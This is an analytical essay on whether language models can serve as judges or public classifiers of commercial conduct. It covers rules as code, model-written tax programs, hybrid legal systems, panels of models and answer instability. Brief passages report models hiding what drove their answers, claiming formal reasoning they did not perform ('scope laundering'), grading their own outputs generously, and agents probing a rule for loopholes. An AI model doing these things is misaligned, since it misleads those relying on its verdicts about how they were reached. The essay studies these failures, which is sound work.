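Many supporters of AI judges reject the premise that the process matters. Eugene Volokh, whom Tasioulas discusses, would accept an AI judge if its opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do. Tasioulas distinguishes complying with a rule, which requires being guided by it, from conforming to it, which requires only that decisions fit it. Volokh asks only for conformity. Richard Susskind likewise calls it a fallacy to assume that machines must work the way people do. Cass Sunstein points out that human judges are inconsistent. Some are harsher than others, and judges may even rule differently after their football team loses.

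Sunstein's point is a fair reply to anyone who holds models to a standard of reliability that courts don't meet. Volokh's panel is less convincing, because it would judge opinions by how persuasive they are, and models can write persuasively for either side. The test would be better if the lawyers checked the sources and decided each case themselves before reading the model's opinion. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Hasday, 2025) proposes consensus, comparison and process as three ways to show that a machine judge is more accurate than a human one.

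*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) proposes a smaller role for models. Judges would consult a model's estimate of ordinary people's views much as they consult a dictionary. They could still depart from the estimate, but they would have to do so openly and explain why. Arbel begins with a lawsuit over a Pepsi advertisement that seemed to offer a fighter jet in exchange for points. The judge dismissed the claim because, in her view, no reasonable person would have taken the advertisement for an offer, but she had no practical way to find out what its teenage audience thought. The accountability argument therefore also counts against unaided judges, since a judge who relies on an unchecked hunch about ordinary people is not very accountable either.

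### What remains when the task is a public label

A public label has a narrower purpose than a court judgment. Suppliers need it to know what the others will treat as forbidden, so capturing the ordinary meaning of a word matters less. Grimmelmann and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the model and its settings would make results repeatable, but they object that an arbitrary choice makes the answer harder to justify as a measure of meaning. An arbitrary choice can be harmless when the goal is coordination, as with choosing which side of the road to drive on.

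The longer-name rule still fails in the coordination model, though for a different reason. A supplier whose name is shorter than the retailer's would lose every complaint, so she would gain nothing by joining boycotts, and in the two-buyer model the arrangement fails without her. But some rules that look just as silly can work in the model. For example, somebody could toss a coin once for each kind of complaint and publish the results as rulings, which would cover about half of a buyer's grievances. The patient buyer in the earlier example needed only 26 percent, so she would defend these rulings, but the less patient buyer, who needed 58 percent, would not.

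Tossing the coin after each complaint would be much worse. In the earlier two-period example, where honesty earned 171, a cheat who faced a joint boycott only half the time would earn 185.5 on average. Cheating earns more than honesty unless the label comes out "wrongful" at least 68 percent of the time. The reliability gap therefore matters for a public label, and publishing a single verdict for everyone does not close it. Hadfield and Weingast let the seller check in advance, but that won't deter him from cheating if the answer may be different once somebody complains.

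Traders also need the classifier's reasons to predict how it will label new cases. Grimmelmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which models relied on hints in their prompts without mentioning them in their written reasoning. If a classifier's stated reasons leave out what drove its verdict, suppliers who plan by those reasons will sometimes be surprised by later verdicts.

If authority comes from social recognition, a model would have all the authority it needs for coordination once traders treated its labels as decisive. The objection about authority then becomes a question of whether people would take part, and they may be reluctant to. Avery points to evidence that people grant law less authority when a machine has written it, and the Turkana respondents felt less obliged to enforce a ruling when the elders had skipped a customary step. Purchasing agents may not share that reluctance,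 but their owners can choose not to connect them to the service, or disconnect them later.

Accountability matters most to the retailer, which could lose its business over a false condemnation, while a supplier who joins the mistaken boycott loses only a sale. The coordination model barely addresses such errors. The retailer needs someone who can hear its appeal, admit the mistake and correct it. Calling the verdict a label does not reduce the harm when hundreds of agents refuse the retailer's orders on the same day, so individual cases still need to be decided justly.

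### Models draft, people decide

Many critics would still let judges use models for help. In 2023 the English appeal judge Colin Birss described asking ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and putting the paragraph into a judgment. He already knew what the answer should be, so he could tell whether the summary was right. Grimmelmann and colleagues would also let a judge ask a model for the best arguments against a conclusion the judge has reached. They warn against assuming that the side with the more persuasive machine-written argument is right, because the model's output may be better for one side for an arbitrary reason.

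They accept two further uses. Models could do routine work that people can check against known answers, such as finding choice-of-venue clauses in contracts or defects in court filings. A party could also offer a model's reading as evidence, which the other side could challenge. In the retailer's case, a model might check that the judgment is final and unpaid, and draft the arguments for and against forbidding new orders, but a person would decide whether to forbid them.

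Bridget Dooling would let models do less. She argues that officials have a duty to reason, which limits how far they can delegate that reasoning to a model or even to another person. Unikowsky, who would let models do much more, suggests that a model could make the initial decision on veterans' benefits and the veteran could appeal to a human judge. With public labels, the suppliers' agents might refuse the retailer's orders before anyone considered its appeal. A trade association could prevent that by having a person approve each label before it goes on the register.

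Having people approve the model's labels would be slow. Three reviewers who each handled twenty cases a day could approve sixty labels, barely enough for the fifty doubtful orders a day that one large retailer might generate. Under that pressure, they might approve the model's drafts without checking them. They could save time by ruling only on kinds of conduct, such as ordering during an appeal, and leaving individual orders to the model, but then the model would again decide whether a particular retailer had broken the rule.

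## The case for writing the rules as code

A computer program could apply the rule to each retailer instead. People would still decide which kinds of conduct to forbid, but they would write the rule in a form a machine can compute, so nobody would have to interpret it again for every order. Supporters of this approach, called rules as code, would use language models only to help translate rules into code, or not at all.

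If the suppliers agree to give a customer thirty days to pay a judgment, the rule takes a few lines:

```
if judgment_entered
   and days_unpaid > 30
   and not appeal_pending
   and order_placed
then "forbidden"
else "permitted"
```

Suppose a court enters judgment against the retailer on 1 March and the retailer's agent places an order on 10 April, forty days later, with the debt unpaid and no appeal. All four conditions hold, and the program returns "forbidden". Now suppose the retailer appealed on 20 March and the court has not yet ruled. The third condition fails, and the program returns "permitted".

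When the rules are written as a program, every supplier who enters the same facts gets the same label, which isn't guaranteed with a judge model that samples its answers. The retailer's agent can also run the program before it orders, which is the private check the seller can make in Hadfield and Weingast's model. Traders can run their own copies, so they don't have to disclose their business to a central service.

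### Where the program stops

Suppose the suppliers now add "unless the debt is disputed in good faith". A programmer can write `and not disputed_in_good_faith` in a few seconds, and the program will run, but somebody has to judge whether the dispute is in good faith and enter the answer. The retailer may say that the goods on the old invoice arrived damaged, although it made that argument in court, lost, and has not appealed. It could be sincere, or it could be stalling.

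The programmer could substitute something easier to check, such as a written objection within fourteen days of the judgment. The program could then decide cases by itself again, but it would be applying a different test. It would pass a retailer whose agent automatically objects to every judgment and fail an honest firm that telephoned the supplier to explain.

"Good faith" is an open-textured term, meaning that its definition does not settle how it applies to new cases. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that legislators often choose such terms so that courts can decide case by case. The paper argues that nobody can break these terms down into well-defined factors, and that this makes them hard for language models too.

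Even the plain parts of the rule leave choices open. Do the thirty days run from the judgment or from the day the retailer learned of it? Does paying half the debt count? Programmers have to answer such questions before the program will run. Supporters see this as an advantage because traders learn the answers before anyone is accused.

### From the British Nationality Act to Catala

In 1986 Marek Sergot and colleagues at Imperial College London published a version of the British Nationality Act in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. A Prolog programmer writes down rules and facts, then asks a question. The system works backwards from the question. It looks for a rule that would give the answer and tries to prove each of that rule's conditions. The project drew heavy criticism, which von Cossel (2026) reviews in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*. Critics objected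 that logic could not handle open texture and that the team had consulted too few legal experts.

Later projects have concentrated on tax, where most rules are calculations. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced Catala, one of the best-known languages, in 2021. A lawyer and a programmer work through a statute together, attaching code to each line. Like statutes, Catala code can state a general rule and then list exceptions. In the suppliers' rule, orders are permitted by default, an unpaid judgment is an exception, and a pending appeal is an exception to that exception.

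*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes an extension of Catala that could warn people about defects in the rules. If two rules give incompatible results, the program reports a conflict, and if no rule applies, it returns an empty result, which signals a gap. A judge model given the same defective rules might pick an answer, and nobody would learn that the rules needed repair.

Writing rules as code by hand is expensive. Direct File, an American government system for filing tax returns, took more than two years and $16 million to build. Code also does not make the law public by itself. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) cites the legal scholar Sarah Lawsky's argument that forms, worksheets and software already formalise tax law in practice, but often obscure its structure.

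### Norms that agents can read

Researchers who built communities of software agents before language models usually wrote the norms in code as well. Some systems made violations impossible, as if the ordering software blocked the retailer's order. Others let agents break a norm and face a sanction. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, designed a language for systems of the second kind in which the agents themselves impose the sanctions.

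In one example, an agent, Alice, has three seconds to complete a task. If Alice fails and has no emergency, the program issues a fine. Another norm then obliges a second agent, Bob, to collect the fine within two seconds. If Bob does not, another rule orders Bob's removal from the system.

The suppliers could use the same device to make their boycott a duty, so that a supplier who accepted the retailer's order would face a penalty too. That might discourage the free riding that worried Hadfield and Weingast in larger groups. But someone still has to remove Bob, and a group without a central enforcer may have nobody to do it.

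Coded norms are also easy to change. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, call older rule-based systems a "glass box" because engineers can trace each step and edit the stored rules, though the systems fail on questions the rules don't cover. A language model has no stored rules to edit, so its operator can either put a new norm in the prompt, where it lasts for one session, or retrain the model at considerable cost. If the suppliers shorten thirty days to fourteen, a programmer changes one number in the code. If they use models instead, every operator has to update its prompt, and the model may still favour the usual commercial term, as models did in Arbel and Hoffman's contract tests.

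*Law-Following AI* (2025) argues that much of the scholarship on hard-coding law into machines rests on the outdated assumption that machines cannot interpret laws written in ordinary language. Leading models can already do so with some reliability, and they can look up statutes and cases. The article therefore proposes that agents follow a broad range of existing laws directly. This is a practical way to cover so many laws, since nobody is going to code all of criminal and tort law for purchasing agents. But coordination also requires different agents to read the law the same way. The article would let an agent take some actions that it judges may be illegal, and two agents could judge the same legal risk differently.

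### Can a model write the program?

If models could translate rules reliably, code would become much cheaper. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested this on 100 invented tax cases under nine sections of the American tax code, which earlier researchers had edited to remove ambiguity. A model either calculated the tax directly, wrote a Prolog program for both the rules and the facts, or translated only the facts for use with rules that people had already coded. In the third method it also saw five similar cases that people had translated. A program that failed to run within ten seconds counted as no answer. GPT-5's results were:

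| Method | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates directly | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| Codes the rules and the facts | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| Codes only the facts | 86 | 9 | 5 |

When GPT-5 coded everything, about one in five of the answers it gave were wrong, not much better than with direct calculation. With human-coded rules, about one in ten were wrong. But o3, another OpenAI model, improved from 56 correct answers to 75 when it wrote its own programs. Jurayj and colleagues also tried accepting an answer only if two methods agreed. When direct calculation and the human-coded rules had to give the same result, GPT-4.1 got 47 cases right and none wrong, but left 53 unanswered. That might be acceptable for a public classifier if avoiding false condemnations is a priority.

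Models did worse on harder problems. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,232 tasks on tax, airline baggage, immigration and housing, and tested models from 2025 on the hardest ones. The best score on the tax calculations was 44.4 percent. Scores also depended heavily on the prompt. Adding worked examples raised the share of baggage problems that o3 coded correctly from 18.5 to 90.8 percent, but cut its score on the tax problems from 44.4 to 15.2 percent.

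Many of the failed programs in *DeonticBench* ran normally and returned a wrong answer. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a model from January 2024 that made both this kind of error and a less dangerous one. The model used a function it had invented, so the program stopped at once. It also wrote a check that came out true regardless of the facts, an error that only careful testing could reveal.

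Newer models translate rules into code far better, at least for tax forms. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models write a separate function for each box on American tax forms. They ran the program on sample returns, compared every box with its known value, and had the model rewrite any function that gave a wrong result. They then tested the finished program on accountant-written returns the model had never seen. GPT-6 completed 66 percent of returns correctly when it used web search but no code. The program it wrote in one attempt completed 95 percent correctly, and the repaired program completed 100 percent. The first figure seems to come from about fifty returns and the others from about forty, so the comparison is not exact, but the gap is large.

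Repairs mattered more for other models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 64 percent without code, 52.5 percent with its first program, and 85 percent after repairs. Passing the sample returns is also limited evidence that a program is correct, because those returns exercised only 44 percent of the program's branches, the alternative paths it can take for different facts. Han and colleagues checked 50 of Opus 5.5's functions against reference code. They proved 43 equivalent and found that seven could give different results. The model was wrong in six of those seven, and the reference code was wrong in the other, where it gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000.

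One of their failures shows the risk of perfect consistency. GPT-5.5 got 91 percent of the boxes right for the 2024 tax year but only 35 percent of the returns, mainly because it had miscoded the line that calculates refunds, so every taxpayer who was due a refund got a wrong result. A similar mistake in the suppliers' program would put every retailer with a pending appeal under boycott, though the suppliers would need to fix only one line.

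Contracts leave far more unsaid than tax forms, which are unusually explicit. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models could tell if clauses from confidentiality agreements supported a statement, contradicted it or did neither. The models translated the text into logical formulas, and a solver (a program that tests whether formulas can all be true together) determined the answer. This method scored between 42 and 75 percent, and for four of the five models it did worse than asking the model directly.

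The main obstacle was unstated assumptions. One clause allowed a recipient to use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. A lawyer might infer that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, but this does not strictly follow unless someone adds the premise that the agreement states the purpose. Even trained annotators agreed on only 81 percent of the examples. When Wang and colleagues asked the models to run the solver themselves, some reported conclusions without carrying out the formal reasoning. The researchers call this "scope laundering". It would be especially harmful in a public classifier, because suppliers would trust a guess as if it were a calculation.

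### Just outside the rule

A correct program can still be easy to evade. The retailer could place three months of orders during the thirty days, file a hopeless appeal on day 29, or order through a sister company that has no judgment against it. *Law-Following AI* compares agents that obey the law only when it benefits them to a drug smuggler who carefully keeps to the speed limit. Such an agent could run thousands of variations of a purchase through the suppliers' program and choose one labelled "permitted".

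Each successful evasion is a wrong that the public label misses. In the two-buyer model, a patient buyer would tolerate many of these, so a crude rule can survive considerable evasion, but agents that search for gaps systematically might produce more than even she would accept. The suppliers could close each gap as they found it, but each change would make the rule somewhat less stable, and it would be unfair to use the new version to condemn orders already placed.

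A broader rule could forbid any arrangement meant to let a debtor keep trading without paying. It would cover the hopeless appeal, the sister company, and tricks that nobody had foreseen. But suppliers might disagree about which arrangements qualify, and a retailer with a genuine sister company could not be sure that it complied. Under the coded rule, an honest retailer knows that paying by day thirty is enough. Rewriting the rule in more precise English, a milder remedy, would reduce disagreement but not eliminate it.

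The argument for code seems to me hard to reject in substance when a rule depends on dates, sums or whether a judgment exists, because interpreting such rules adds variation and catches very little extra wrongdoing. The argument is much weaker when a rule depends on motives.

### Sending only the hard words to a model

A hybrid system would calculate the dates in code and ask a model only whether the dispute is in good faith. Von Cossel tested this kind of design on a German law against incitement to hatred. Under that law, a post is illegal only if it attacks someone, the target belongs to a protected category, and the post is liable to disturb the public peace. The model answers narrow yes-or-no questions, each with short guidance from a legal researcher, and ordinary logic combines the answers. Building and refining the system took seven or eight hours.

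On 868 posts, the three best models had a precision of 80 to 86 percent, meaning that annotators also considered this share of the flagged posts illegal. The models found 82 to 89 percent of the illegal posts. When the same models received the definitions and the logic in a single long prompt, their precision was only 34 to 49 percent. They had much the same information, so the improvement probably came from separating the questions and combining the answers in code. With one prompt, models tended to confuse offensive posts with illegal ones. A model judging the retailer might similarly classify a permitted order as forbidden because the retailer is known for paying late.

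Von Cossel is affiliated with the company behind the method, and the annotators were mostly laypeople. On 102 posts labelled by a legal expert, the best precision was 62 percent, though only nine of those posts were illegal. The design can also miss many illegal posts, because one mistaken "no" on a required condition is enough to clear a post. GPT-5 mini detected just 14 percent of the illegal posts in the larger set. If "forbidden" requires three open-textured conditions, and a model judges each correctly 90 percent of the time with independent errors, it would correctly label only 73 percent of forbidden orders. It would also wrongly forbid about 8 percent of orders that fail exactly one condition.

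The hybrid closest to the retailer's case applies a rule of Dutch bankruptcy law that lets the person managing a bankrupt firm's assets undo certain earlier transactions that harmed creditors. Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026), in *Machina Pauliana*, wrote the rule in Catala with help from an insolvency practitioner and a legal scholar. Models extracted the facts and decided three open-textured questions: whether the transaction was voluntary, whether it harmed creditors, and whether those involved knew or should have known that it would.

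Three models each reached the court's result in six or seven of ten cases. Most of the cases came from a journal that publishes legally interesting decisions, so they were harder than usual. The models did worst on knowledge, the question most like good faith. Giving them up to ten earlier judgments to consult made no clear difference to their scores.

The code caught one plain mistake. A model stated that a 2005 transaction fell within a year of a 2009 bankruptcy, which would have created a presumption that the parties knew of the harm. The Catala program compared the dates and rejected the presumption, but the model's written explanation still contained the error. If a public register printed that explanation beside the label, traders would learn the wrong rule.

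Code could not help when the models disagreed about what an earlier judgment implied. In one case, a firm had passed a payment on to a third party. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 cited the same precedent but reached opposite conclusions about whether this had harmed creditors. Gemini treated the payment as reducing the money available to creditors. GPT-5.5 treated it as the correction of a bank's mistake, as the court had.

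## One authoritative model or several

When Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 produced opposite conclusions from the same Dutch precedent, the researchers could check both against the court's decision, but the suppliers would have no such ruling to consult. If half of them followed Gemini and half followed GPT-5.5, half might refuse the retailer's order while the rest shipped it.

One solution is to name a single model for everyone to follow. Hadfield and Weingast's uniqueness attribute supports this, since even a more accurate rival would weaken the first source if some people followed it instead. Querying one model also costs less than querying several, and traders can get used to how it tends to classify conduct.

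The objection to a single authoritative model is that its mistakes would affect every supplier, much as a bug in a coded rule would. If the model favoured large firms, or its owner biased it, suppliers would have no second verdict to compare with its own. People who worry about this would rather combine the votes of several models from different developers.

### What five votes could add

The mathematical case for panels of models goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 work on majority decisions. If each voter is right more often than wrong, and voters make their mistakes independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If five models are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, all five are right in 32.8 percent of cases, exactly four in 41.0 percent, and exactly three in 20.5 percent, so a majority vote is right 94.2 percent of the time.

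Now suppose that in half of all cases the five models' errors are perfectly correlated, so the models are all right or all wrong together. In those cases the panel is no more accurate than one model. Its overall accuracy falls to 87.1 percent, the average of 80 and 94.2, which halves its advantage over a single model.

The shared draws reduce the reliability of unanimous verdicts even more. A unanimous panel of five models is wrong about 0.1 percent of the time if the models are independent, but 15 percent of the time with the shared draws.

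A panel also limits the damage if somebody captures one of its members. Suppose one of the five always answers "permitted" and the others stay independent. The panel still catches 82 percent of violations, or 51 percent if two members are captured, while a sole model captured in the same way would catch none.

### How independent the models are

Rival developers train their models on much of the same public text, tune them with similar methods and test them on the same benchmarks. If most of that text treats a month's delay in paying as normal, models from different companies will probably all do the same. In Arbel and Hoffman's contract tests, all six models got the same five contracts wrong, so a vote among them would not have corrected those errors.

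In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. On one leaderboard with 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. The actual pairs agreed 60 percent of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

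Statisticians can convert such overlap into a number of independent votes. If n judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In the five-model example ρ is 0.5, so the panel is worth 1.7 votes. Adding more models cannot raise the value above 1/ρ, which here is 2.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had newer models choose the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check product data for online shops. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used the largest panel, with 32 models.

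| Source | Panel | Average error correlation | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 models | not given | 2.0 to 2.2 |

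The three leading models came from three companies, yet they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Nobody has established why. Some cases are hard for every judge, but in Kohli's main test they explained less than 14 percent of the panel's shortfall against independent voting. To test whether shared preference training makes models' errors more alike, Hossain and colleagues gave three small models a common form of it, and the correlation between their errors fell slightly. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation in Kohli's test. Polling one model repeatedly would also be a poor way to get independent votes.

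These figures measure overlap, and a panel with few effective votes can still be accurate. On a general set of answers, each of the three leading models was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, and their majority vote was right 93.3 percent of the time. On a harder set about safety, the three models averaged 71 percent, and their majority vote was right 68 percent of the time.

### Choosing the judges

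Early results had made panels look better than this. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared a panel of three small models with GPT-4, then the usual judge. The panel agreed with human graders more closely on all three sets of factual questions and cost about an eighth as much. GPT-4's instructions were part of the problem, since telling it not to "overthink" closed most of the gap on the set where it did worst. The panel's errors still had the smallest spread across the systems it graded, while each individual judge tended to grade its own answers most generously.

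A panel of models does not always outperform its best member. In Kohli's three main tests, the best single model clearly beat the panel in two, by 84.2 percent to 77.7 percent in one of them, and tied with it in the third. The panel in *SynthAVE*, however, beat every one of its judges. An operator can find the best model only by testing models on cases with known answers, and the model that is best on invoices may not be best on appeals. For an operator without such tests, a panel reduces the risk of relying on a bad judge.

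The models with the highest scores are also likely to fail together, so a panel can benefit from including some weaker ones. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth, and the replacements between fifteenth and thirty-second. The new panels had more varied errors and were slightly more accurate, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small open ones, the panel's worth doubled to 3.8 votes on the general set. Its accuracy there was 91.5 percent, a little below that of the three leading models alone, but on the safety set it was more accurate than those three, at 71.3 percent.

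This suggests that the suppliers could use a panel of perhaps five models with different weaknesses. Kohli found that five judges provided 90 percent of the independence that nine did.

### Lenient and strict judges

Models can also agree about the facts and the rule but differ in how severely they apply it. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni et al., 2025) compared the marks, from 0 to 10, that three legal experts and four judge models gave to 50 model-written law exam answers. GPT-4o marked 1.19 points above the experts' average and DeepSeek-R1 0.69 above, while Gemini 2.5 Pro marked 0.33 below and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.39 below.

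Suppose similar differences appeared when models scored conduct, and a score below 5 meant "forbidden". An order that people would score at 4.5 would get about 5.7 from GPT-4o and 4.1 from Claude, so GPT-4o would permit it and Claude would forbid it. An operator with a sample of human scores could correct for each model's average leniency or harshness. Disagreements about particular cases would remain, and they may be largest where people also disagree. The experts' marks differed from each other by almost two points on average, and the gap between the models' marks and theirs tended to be larger on answers the experts disagreed about.

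Fan and colleagues used GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B as a panel of judges and took the lowest of their marks. They then compared the panel with each of three experts, testing which came closer to the average of the other two experts. The panel came closer on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on the expert, although two of its three members failed the same test on their own. Taking the lowest mark also countered favouritism by Qwen3-32B, which gave its own exam answers an average of 57 out of 100, while the other two judges gave them about 45.

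Taking the lowest mark probably worked because the judges' marks were too high to begin with. If the same rule were applied to conduct, an adverse judgment from one harsh or captured model would be enough to start a boycott of the retailer.

### When each side brings its own judge

If the suppliers accepted a verdict from any reputable model, the retailer would look for a lenient one. Suppose its order is forbidden, and it asks five independent models that are each right 80 percent of the time. It has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one "permitted". If the five act as one model in half of all cases and independently in the rest, the chance is still 44 percent. A supplier that wanted an excuse to drop a customer could look for a strict model in the same way.

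Honest suppliers would also have trouble coordinating if each followed a different model. In the earlier two-supplier game, a supplier earned 1.5 per case when both followed the same source. If they follow two independent models that are each right 80 percent of the time, the labels match in only 68 percent of cases, and the supplier earns 0.7. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the labels match in 84 percent of cases and the supplier earns 1.1. Correlated errors therefore help suppliers who follow separate models coordinate, though sometimes on a wrong verdict, even though the same correlation makes a panel of models less accurate.

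The use of many models does not guarantee the retailer a second chance either. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers, each interviewing the quarter of applicants that its own randomly chosen model ranked highest. With 20 employers, around 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3 percent if the rankings had been random. If models tend to misclassify a retailer's situation, every supplier could similarly refuse to deal with it, and there would be no public verdict for it to contest.

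### One verdict from several votes

A panel of several models could produce the single label that uniqueness requires, just as appeal courts often have several judges but issue one ruling. The panel's operator would fix the members and the voting rule in advance, send every model the same statement of facts, and enter one combined label on the register. Suppliers would follow that label however the individual models had voted.

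The operator could also publish the individual votes so traders could see how close a case was. But a retailer that lost three to two could then cite the two votes in its favor. The suppliers would need to agree beforehand that only the combined label counts.

Elaborate ways of weighting the votes seem to add little. The reliable methods that Kohli tried recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy that the panel lost through shared errors. Hossain and colleagues used small sets of trusted examples to choose among several rules for eight outside datasets, and they chose a plain majority each time.

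A more important decision is how many votes it should take to forbid something. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies a cautious rule for database code written by models, under which a committee accepts the code only if every judge agrees. Since a false condemnation could ruin the retailer, the suppliers might want a unanimous vote before they forbid an order. For five models that are each right 80 percent of the time, the results would be:

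| Votes needed to forbid | Violations caught, independent models | Violations caught, half of cases shared | Permitted orders condemned, independent models | Permitted orders condemned, half of cases shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 87.1% | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 73.7% | 76.9% | 0.7% | 10.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | 56.4% | 0.03% | 10.0% |

Requiring unanimity almost eliminates false condemnations when the models err independently, but when they share errors it only reduces the rate from 12.9 to 10.0 percent, and the panel catches just 56.4 percent of violations. That detection rate would be acceptable to the patient buyer from the earlier example but is slightly too low for the less patient one.

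A case that splits the panel still needs a definite label. A sensible rule would treat the conduct as "permitted" for now and refer the case to people, whose decision would then guide the panel in similar cases. In Kohli's main test, the panel was right on 90.9 percent of questions when it was unanimous and 63.1 percent when it was split, so split votes identify the cases where human attention is most useful.

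They may also pick out too many cases. Kohli's panel split on 681 of 1,000 questions, though the selection deliberately included many that people disagree about. At that rate, human reviewers would get about 34 of the retailer's fifty doubtful orders a day.

The reviewers shouldn't use the size of the split to estimate how people would divide. Li and colleagues found that the spread of answers from their 32 models estimated the spread among people about as accurately as asking two to four people chosen at random. The reviewers would also have to check a sample of the unanimous cases, since about one in eleven of Kohli's unanimous verdicts was wrong.

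## Does the same question get the same answer?

So far each model on a panel has cast one vote per case, but a model often votes differently when asked again. A model has repeat stability if it gives the same verdict when asked the identical question again. It has rewording sensitivity if its verdict changes when the same question is asked in different words. Suppliers who consult a model separately need it to have high repeat stability and low rewording sensitivity, because they ask at different times and will rarely describe the retailer in the same words.

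### Twenty identical calls

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether models answer the same question the same way each time. They used 500 American federal appeals that were hard questions because one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each side, and changed the names so that models would be less likely to recognise the case. They then asked three models which party should win, 20 times per question, with identical text and the temperature at 0. They called a model unstable on a question if even one of the 20 answers named a different winner.

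Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. o1 was tested on 50 of the questions and was unstable on 14 of them. That is a lower rate than GPT-4o's, even though OpenAI had fixed o1's temperature at 1, which makes answers vary more.

This is a strict measure. A model that names the same winner in 95 percent of calls has a 64 percent chance of counting as unstable over 20 calls, yet two people who each ask it once will get different answers only 9.5 percent of the time. On many questions, only a few of the answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 differed.

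A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers that the same model had given to the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. One case depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and the models found that it did in some runs but not in others. The term "good faith" would also let them reach either answer. A supplier who reads one well-argued answer therefore can't tell from it that the next might be the opposite.

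The three models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on 24 of the 500, about twice as many as chance would produce. To find out which disputes were risky, an operator would have to test the model it planned to use.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

At a temperature of 0, the program always takes the highest-scoring token, so identical scores would produce identical text. But the scores can vary slightly between runs, because computers round as they add and the order of addition can therefore change the total. With three digits of precision, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. A language model does an enormous number of such additions for every token.

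The order of the additions can depend on how busy the server is. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its software may group the additions differently when the batch changes size. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the content of the other requests makes no difference, because only the grouping of the arithmetic changes. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could not confirm that this caused their results, since the companies do not disclose how they run their models.

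Such tiny differences change the output only when two tokens are almost tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities vary negligibly between runs when they are near 0 or 1, but significantly when they are between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that writes two pages of reasons before answering has hundreds of points where its output could diverge, compared with one for a model that answers in a single word.

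Engineers know how to prevent this. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, showed how to keep the order of additions the same for every batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) treats this work as a tool of governance. Systems built this way can reproduce their output exactly, but they still run noticeably slower, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). *LLM-42* proposes reducing the overhead by enforcing exact repetition only for the requests that need it, which would suit a service that handles a few public verdicts among much other traffic.

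An operator that runs its own model could therefore promise the same answer to the same text. One that rents a model depends on the provider, and some providers do not let customers set the temperature. Even when answers repeat exactly, rounding still decides close questions. It decides them the same way each time for identical text, but adding a comma to the question could change the answer.

### Have newer models become more stable?

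The three models in the main appeals test are now several generations old. Later tests used different questions and measures, so their results are only roughly comparable.

National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) describes a test of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, with 1,000 runs per task. The models were 97 to 100 percent consistent on multiple-choice questions about law, but only 17 to 61 percent consistent when applying legal principles to new facts. Consistency on the application tasks rose to between 62 and 92 percent when the prompts contained fewer and shorter subtasks. Answers counted as consistent only if both the reasoning and the outcome matched, so the outcomes alone were probably more consistent. The improvement with shorter prompts is a good reason to ask a judge model one narrow question at a time.

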